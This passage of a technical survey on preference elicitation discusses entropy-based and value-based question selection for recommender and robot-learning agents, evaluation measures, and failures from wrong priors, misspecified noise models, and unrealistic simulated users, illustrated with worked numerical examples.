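*Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a car recommender that uses entropy to decide when to stop asking questions. For each attribute the customer hasn't mentioned, it calculates the entropy, a measure of how much the cars that meet her requirements so far vary in that attribute. It asks about the attribute with the highest entropy, and stops when no attribute's entropy is above 0.3 bits, when it reaches its question limit, or when she sounds impatient.

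This entropy depends only on the mix of remaining cars and doesn't measure what the customer cares about. If 40% of the remaining cars run on petrol, 35% are hybrids and 25% are electric, fuel type has an entropy of 1.56 bits, and the system may ask about it even if she doesn't care. If 95% are automatic and 5% are manual, the entropy is 0.29 bits, so the system won't ask about the gearbox, even if she is one of the few customers who insist on a manual. An EVOI rule would take into account how many customers care and how much they would lose if the system didn't ask.

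The system handles its remaining uncertainty more sensibly. It groups its final suggestions into rows by whichever unsettled attribute varies most, for example with hybrids in one row and electric cars in another, so the customer can settle that attribute by choosing a car. This is close to a shortlist that covers the range of likely tastes, except that the rows cover the variety in the catalogue instead.

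Tran and colleagues tested the system on 150 simulated customers based on car reviews, with a language model as the judge. For short requests, using entropy to choose the questions raised the share of suitable cars among the top nine from 88.0% to 90.3% with one ranking method and from 84.8% to 88.7% with the other. These gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The entropy rule had a clearer effect on the questions. With it, the system asked for something new in 95% of its questions, compared with 60% without it.

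For long, detailed requests, making the list more varied lowered the share of suitable cars, from 83.7% to 74.4% with one ranking method. But that measure counts every car on the list, while a customer buys only one, so a varied list can suit her better even if more of the cars on it are wrong for her.

The researchers also asked 12 people to compare the system's suggestions after zero, one and two questions. Nine preferred the suggestions after two questions, and ten thought the suggestions made without any questions were the worst. This supports asking something, but it can't show when to stop, since nobody tried a third question. The simulations didn't vary the threshold of 0.3 either.

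Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, go further in treating knowledge of the user as the goal. They took written profiles of people's tastes in films and deleted the details one by one, starting with the most specific. They then trained a language model to ask the question that would recover each missing detail. The model therefore starts with broad topics such as genre and moves on to directors and special effects. In the tests, it kept asking until it had rebuilt the whole profile or asked ten questions.

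Training raised the overlap between the rebuilt and the true profile from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers did not test whether the recommendations improved. A fondness for special effects counts towards the score even if it would never change which film the system recommends. The stopping rule works only in a simulation, because a real recommender has no true profile to compare with its own. A designer would need a different stopping rule to use these questions in practice, and EVOI is an obvious candidate.

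### Learning from people when to ask

A recommender can also learn when to ask by imitating human judgement, without calculating uncertainty or value. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, began by asking 328 people to choose between replies at different points in a conversation. Early on, when the customer's wishes were vague, most preferred questions about attributes, such as which genres she likes. Later they increasingly preferred questions about particular items. That order makes sense for an agent that might have to stop at any moment, because the items in a late question can also serve as recommendations.

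Xia and colleagues then used a language model to pick out 3,437 turns in 999 conversations about films where the recommender might need to ask about preferences. Three people judged each turn. In about 60% of the turns, a majority thought the recommender should ask, but individual judgements differed a great deal. Agreement was 0.244 on whether to ask and 0.531 on what kind of question to ask, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

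The researchers trained a model on these labels to choose between asking, recommending and general conversation. It made the labelled choice 62% of the time, versus about 46% for always choosing general conversation. In 31.4% of cases, its top ten films included the one the human recommender had suggested, compared with 27.4% for the best earlier system. When the researchers supplied the labelled choices, that figure rose only to 34.2%.

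The low agreement limits what any model can learn from such labels. People judged whether a question seemed appropriate at that point, and nobody checked whether the answer led to a better recommendation. Asking at a natural moment helps keep a user patient, but a model trained on these labels may still ask polite questions whose answers make no difference to the recommendation. To learn the value of a question, the model would need records of what users said next and how satisfied they were with their final choice.

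## Checking that the procedure works

A test of an elicitation procedure has to measure both what the agent learned about the user and how well it chose for her, because a procedure can do well on one and badly on the other. The test also needs some users who don't behave as the agent expects, because without them, the test would miss several common failures.

### Measuring learning and measuring decisions

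Researchers measure learning by computing the entropy of the final belief, comparing the estimated weights with the true ones, or testing whether the agent can predict the answers to held-out questions. They measure decision quality by computing the final regret, checking how well the agent ranks the items, or scoring the items it showed along the way. That last measure changed most in the earlier simulations that weighted information against quality.

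Entropy needs the most caution because it reflects only the agent's confidence, so it is also low when the agent has settled on the wrong weights.

Similarity to the true weights is a better measure of learning, but an agent that scores higher on it can still make a worse recommendation. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) measures similarity by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weight vector and vectors drawn from the belief. Alignment is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. In the five-item example, the weight vector is (w, 1 − w). Suppose the true w is 0.5, so that x2 is the best item. An agent that estimates w as 0.46 has an alignment of 0.997 but recommends x1, with a regret of 0.035. An agent that estimates w as 0.65 has a lower alignment, 0.958, but recommends x2, with no regret.

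In the example of the dinner guest with a possible allergy, all the learning measures favour one question and all the decision measures favour the other. For the held-out answers, the agent predicts which dish she would choose from each of the six possible pairs of the four dishes. For the ranking, it orders the dishes by expected utility, and a tie counts as half right.

| Measure | No question | Cuisine question | Allergy question |
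|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy left | 1.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Held-out answers predicted correctly | 77% | 93% | 83% |
| Pairs of dishes ranked correctly | 23% | 40% | 83% |
| Average final regret | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The agent can predict a guest's choices well and still serve her the wrong dinner. After the cuisine question, it predicts that she would choose any dish with nuts over any dish without them, which is right for 90% of guests. But it ranks the nut-free dishes higher because an allergic reaction would be so bad, and that order is wrong for the same 90%.

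Ellis and colleagues point out that a robot may behave badly even when its learned reward is right, because its training on that reward may have failed. Tests of robots should therefore report measures of both the learned reward and the behaviour. In a shop with a fixed catalogue, finding the best item for given weights is trivial, so final regret is enough to judge the procedure. The learning measures help to explain a bad result.

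### Questions that people can answer

The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) says that practical questions must balance informativeness with the reliability of the response. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. It starts with all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, so it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question splits the possible speeds in half, but the person can't see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1.

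Volume removal, a popular method at the time, can lead to such questions. It picks the question with the highest value of

1 − Σ P(r)²,

where P(r) is the probability that the agent assigns to response r. The score is highest when all responses are equally likely, for whatever reason, so an agent can reach the maximum by showing the same item twice. Take the earlier belief in which w is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and logistic answers with γ = 10. Showing x1 twice scores 0.5, while comparing x1 with x2 scores 0.4996. Information gain is 0 bits for the first question and 0.73 bits for the second, because it favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict but the user finds easy.

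Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in three tasks. Fifteen people taught a simulated car to drive and a simulated robot to toss an object into baskets, and twelve taught a physical robot arm, Fetch, to reach a goal past an obstacle. Each person first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers, and then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question.

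People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer information-gain questions in which they couldn't tell the options apart. At the end of those two tasks, the researchers showed each person the behaviour the robot had learned from each set of questions. On average, people significantly preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions. The researchers left the physical arm out of this comparison because computing its best behaviour would have taken too long.

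*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) reports the same study again, so the two reports count as one result. The samples were small, and the study didn't include a method based on decision value. It is good evidence for taking the user's uncertainty into account, but it doesn't show that information gain is better than EVOI, which also gives no value to showing the same item twice. The 2020 paper also mentions later research suggesting that these easy questions may mislead people about how much the robot has learned.

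### When uncertain decisions reveal more

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) found that people's decisions reveal more about their preferences when the right decision is uncertain. This seems to conflict with the case for easy questions.

Their main example is an emergency-room doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) for treating and (1 − c)q for not treating, so the doctor should treat when q is at least c.

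If tests always settled the diagnosis, q would be 0 or 1, all competent doctors would make the same decisions, and no amount of data would reveal c. When q varies, an observer can learn c from the point at which the doctor starts to treat. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p · ε)

decisions, where p is roughly the density of cases with q near c. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this is 74 decisions if q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 738 if cases near the threshold are a tenth as common. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

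The two findings are compatible because the doctor is uncertain about the patient, not about her own preferences. As Bıyık and colleagues explain, a question is informative when the agent is unsure of the answer but the person is sure, and such a decision can meet both conditions. Suppose c is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and an indifferent doctor tosses a coin.

| Probability of a heart attack | Doctor with c = 0.2 | Doctor with c = 0.8 | Information gain |
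|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Treats | Treats | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | Treats | Doesn't treat | 1 bit |
| 0.2 | Tosses a coin | Doesn't treat | 0.31 bits |

The diagnosis is most uncertain at a probability of 0.5, but both doctors find that decision easy, and the observer learns the most from it. At 0.2, one doctor is torn, so the observer learns less from her decision.

The conflict returns when the observer wants a precise estimate. This requires cases close to the doctor's threshold, where a real doctor may hesitate or be inconsistent, but the formula above assumes that she never makes a mistake there. Laidlaw and Russell extend their analysis to doctors who systematically ignore some of the evidence, but not to random slips. An agent that only has to decide on her behalf can avoid most of these hard cases. If its estimate of c is off by 0.05, it makes a wrong decision only when q falls between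 the estimate and the true c, and the expected loss then rises by at most 0.05.

### A wrong prior

An agent that starts with a confident but mistaken belief may not ask any questions. Suppose its prior gives w = 0.8 a probability of 99% and w = 0.2 a probability of 1%, but the two are equally common among users. The agent plans to recommend x4 and expects an average regret of 0.004. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.005, it asks nothing. The half of users with w = 0.2 then have a regret of 0.414 each, so the average regret is 0.207.

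The sign of this failure is a large gap between the regret the agent expects and the regret a test measures. If the agent asks anyway, the answers also reveal the failure. With γ = 10, the agent predicts that 4% of users will choose x1 over x2, but 49% do.

One remedy is a less confident prior. If the agent gave w = 0.2 a probability of 10%, it would expect a regret of 0.041 and ask a question. A single answer of "x1" would then raise that probability to 77%, enough to change the recommendation to x1.

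More data can make a prior worse. Bıyık and colleagues simulated robots that learned from demonstrations of a task before asking questions. One demonstration sped up learning in all three environments. But with the simulated Fetch arm, three demonstrations worked worse than one, though better than none. Good demonstrations are hard to give in that task, and the researchers explain that several poor ones concentrate the robot's belief in the wrong place.

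Merker and colleagues' method of resetting the belief about neglected features addresses this problem. Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, it improved the learned reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. A version that only ruled out irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain seems to come from discarding misleading evidence. But resetting the belief about a feature that the person had taught well throws away good information, and the robot then does worse until new answers replace it.

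### A response model with too little noise

An agent that expects too few mistakes treats each answer as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose w is again 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the agent assumes γ = 10 when the true value is 2. About a third of the time, a user with w = 0.8 will say that she prefers x1 to x2, but the agent assigns this answer a probability of only 3%.

| After she says "x1" by mistake | Agent assumes γ = 10 | Agent assumes γ = 2 |
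|---|---|---|
| Probability that w is 0.2 | 97% | 65% |
| Recommendation | x1 | x1 |
| Regret the agent expects | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Her actual regret is 0.384 in both cases. But if a question carries a penalty of 0.02, the overconfident agent stops, while the other agent has good reason to continue, because asking about x3 and x4 next is worth about 0.04.

To detect this failure, the agent can repeat a question later in the interview. Under the agent's model, a user with w = 0.8 would contradict herself 6% of the time on the question about x1 and x2, but at γ = 2 she does so 45% of the time. The test works only if she has forgotten her first answer.

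*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) explains why expecting too few mistakes is worse than expecting too many. If the user never errs, her true utilities remain among the best explanations of her answers, however much noise the agent assumes. If she does err, the agent assigns her answer a probability of at most e^(−γd) under her true utilities, where d is the utility she gave up. In the example d is 0.344, so this limit is 0.50 at γ = 2 but 0.03 at γ = 10, where the agent expects fewer mistakes. In the paper's simulations, overestimating γ raised regret, while underestimating it did less harm.

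The researchers' remedy is calibration. They give the person a known goal, ask her to answer as if it were her own, and fit γ to her answers. They used four such goals with five answers each. The fitted value improved learning even when people's errors were systematic rather than random. If calibration isn't possible, they recommend assuming more noise.

Assuming too much noise leads to unnecessary questions, and extreme caution can prevent learning altogether. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) finds a similar trade-off for robots that misjudge what a person can demonstrate. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities learns the wrong reward, and one that underestimates them learns nothing.

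A single noise setting can't correct every error. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who walks towards a small reward because she doesn't see a larger one further away. A robot that treats her as far-sighted but noisy misreads what she wants. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who couldn't properly judge the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't realise this concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a wrong assumption about her options moves the robot's belief towards the opposite of the truth.

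In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong and Bhatia prove that an adversary can design tiny biases in the model of a person that cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, so improving the model is worthwhile. A better-fitting model still doesn't guarantee the best choices. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot with the correct setting for how carefully people choose their feedback didn't always have the lowest expected regret.

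### Preferences that the questions change

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that people often start with vague, incomplete wishes and find out what they want only when they see examples. They built a language-model interviewer that asks what a social media feed is for, which topics belong in it, and what makes a post good or bad.

The researchers tested the procedure on 400 people recruited online. Everyone first described a feed in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned each person either to the interview or to written instructions covering similar points, and built a second feed from the result. The two feeds appeared side by side in random order, and each person rated the top 20 posts in both. In the interview group, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred their first one and 23% were neutral. People who got only the written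 instructions were almost evenly split, so a second attempt with some hints doesn't explain the interview group's preference for the new feed.

The interview may have uncovered people's existing preferences or changed them. Since people judged the feeds soon after the interview, the results fit both explanations. In the five-item example, suppose a user starts with w = 0.44, so x1 is best for her. A series of questions about speed moves w to 0.54, and the agent recommends x2. She has no regret when tested at the end of the interview, but if her taste later returns to 0.44, her regret is 0.027.

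The agent can distinguish random mistakes from changing preferences by repeating a question at the end of the interview. Random mistakes change answers in both directions, while an influence from the interview shifts most of them the same way. Researchers can also give similar people the questions in different orders, check whether their final preferences differ, and ask again a few weeks later. If the new preferences last, the agent should give the early answers less weight. If they fade, it should ask about the features in a more balanced way and judge its recommendation by what the person wants later.

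### Simulated users who obey the agent's model

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated users, whose answers often follow the same response model that the agent uses to interpret them. Such tests can show that the calculations work and how many questions the methods need under ideal conditions, but not whether the response model is wrong for real users, because the simulated answers follow that model.

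Bıyık and colleagues' 2020 paper shows how much such a simulation can differ from reality. In a separate study, 15 people trained the Fetch arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated user would teach the robot about equally well either way. But real people struggled to steer the arm, and many of the robots trained only on demonstrations didn't reach for the goal. People strongly preferred the version with questions, though they didn't rate it as easier to use. Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question.

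Simulations can also miss a benefit. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, telling users which feature to focus on brought little lasting benefit, and it hindered a robot that started from the ordinary prior. But the 12 people in their user study did benefit and found the questions easier to answer. The results probably differed because the simulated users already took every feature into account without help, which real people find hard. Still, some participants disliked focusing on one feature and wanted to balance them all, and the group showed no significant overall preference for explanations.

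Researchers can make simulations more demanding by giving the simulated users a different response model from the one the agent assumes. They can have users make more mistakes, ignore a feature or change their minds, and see how quickly regret rises. These simulations still test only the behaviour that researchers thought to include. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) added a user study for this reason, noting that its simulated users follow fixed rules while real decision makers are flexible and explore more as they gain confidence.

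Nobody can observe real people's true utilities. Merker and colleagues therefore assigned people goals, such as keeping a coffee mug upright and away from a laptop, so they could compare the learned reward with a known one. *CRED* also used a known reward in its study of 25 people. Participants answered six questions per task and found *CRED*'s questions easier to evaluate than those of the comparison methods. The study measured learning by the correlation between the learned and true rewards, which doesn't show whether the robot would choose better behaviour. Assigned goals also leave out the hardest part of real elicitation, which is that people may not know what they want.

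The alternative is to let people judge the results by their own tastes, as Popowski and colleagues did. This shows which of two results they prefer, but not whether something better was available. A shop could get closer to measuring true regret by letting a random sample of customers browse the whole catalogue after the recommendation. It would then record how often they switch and how much more they like the new item.
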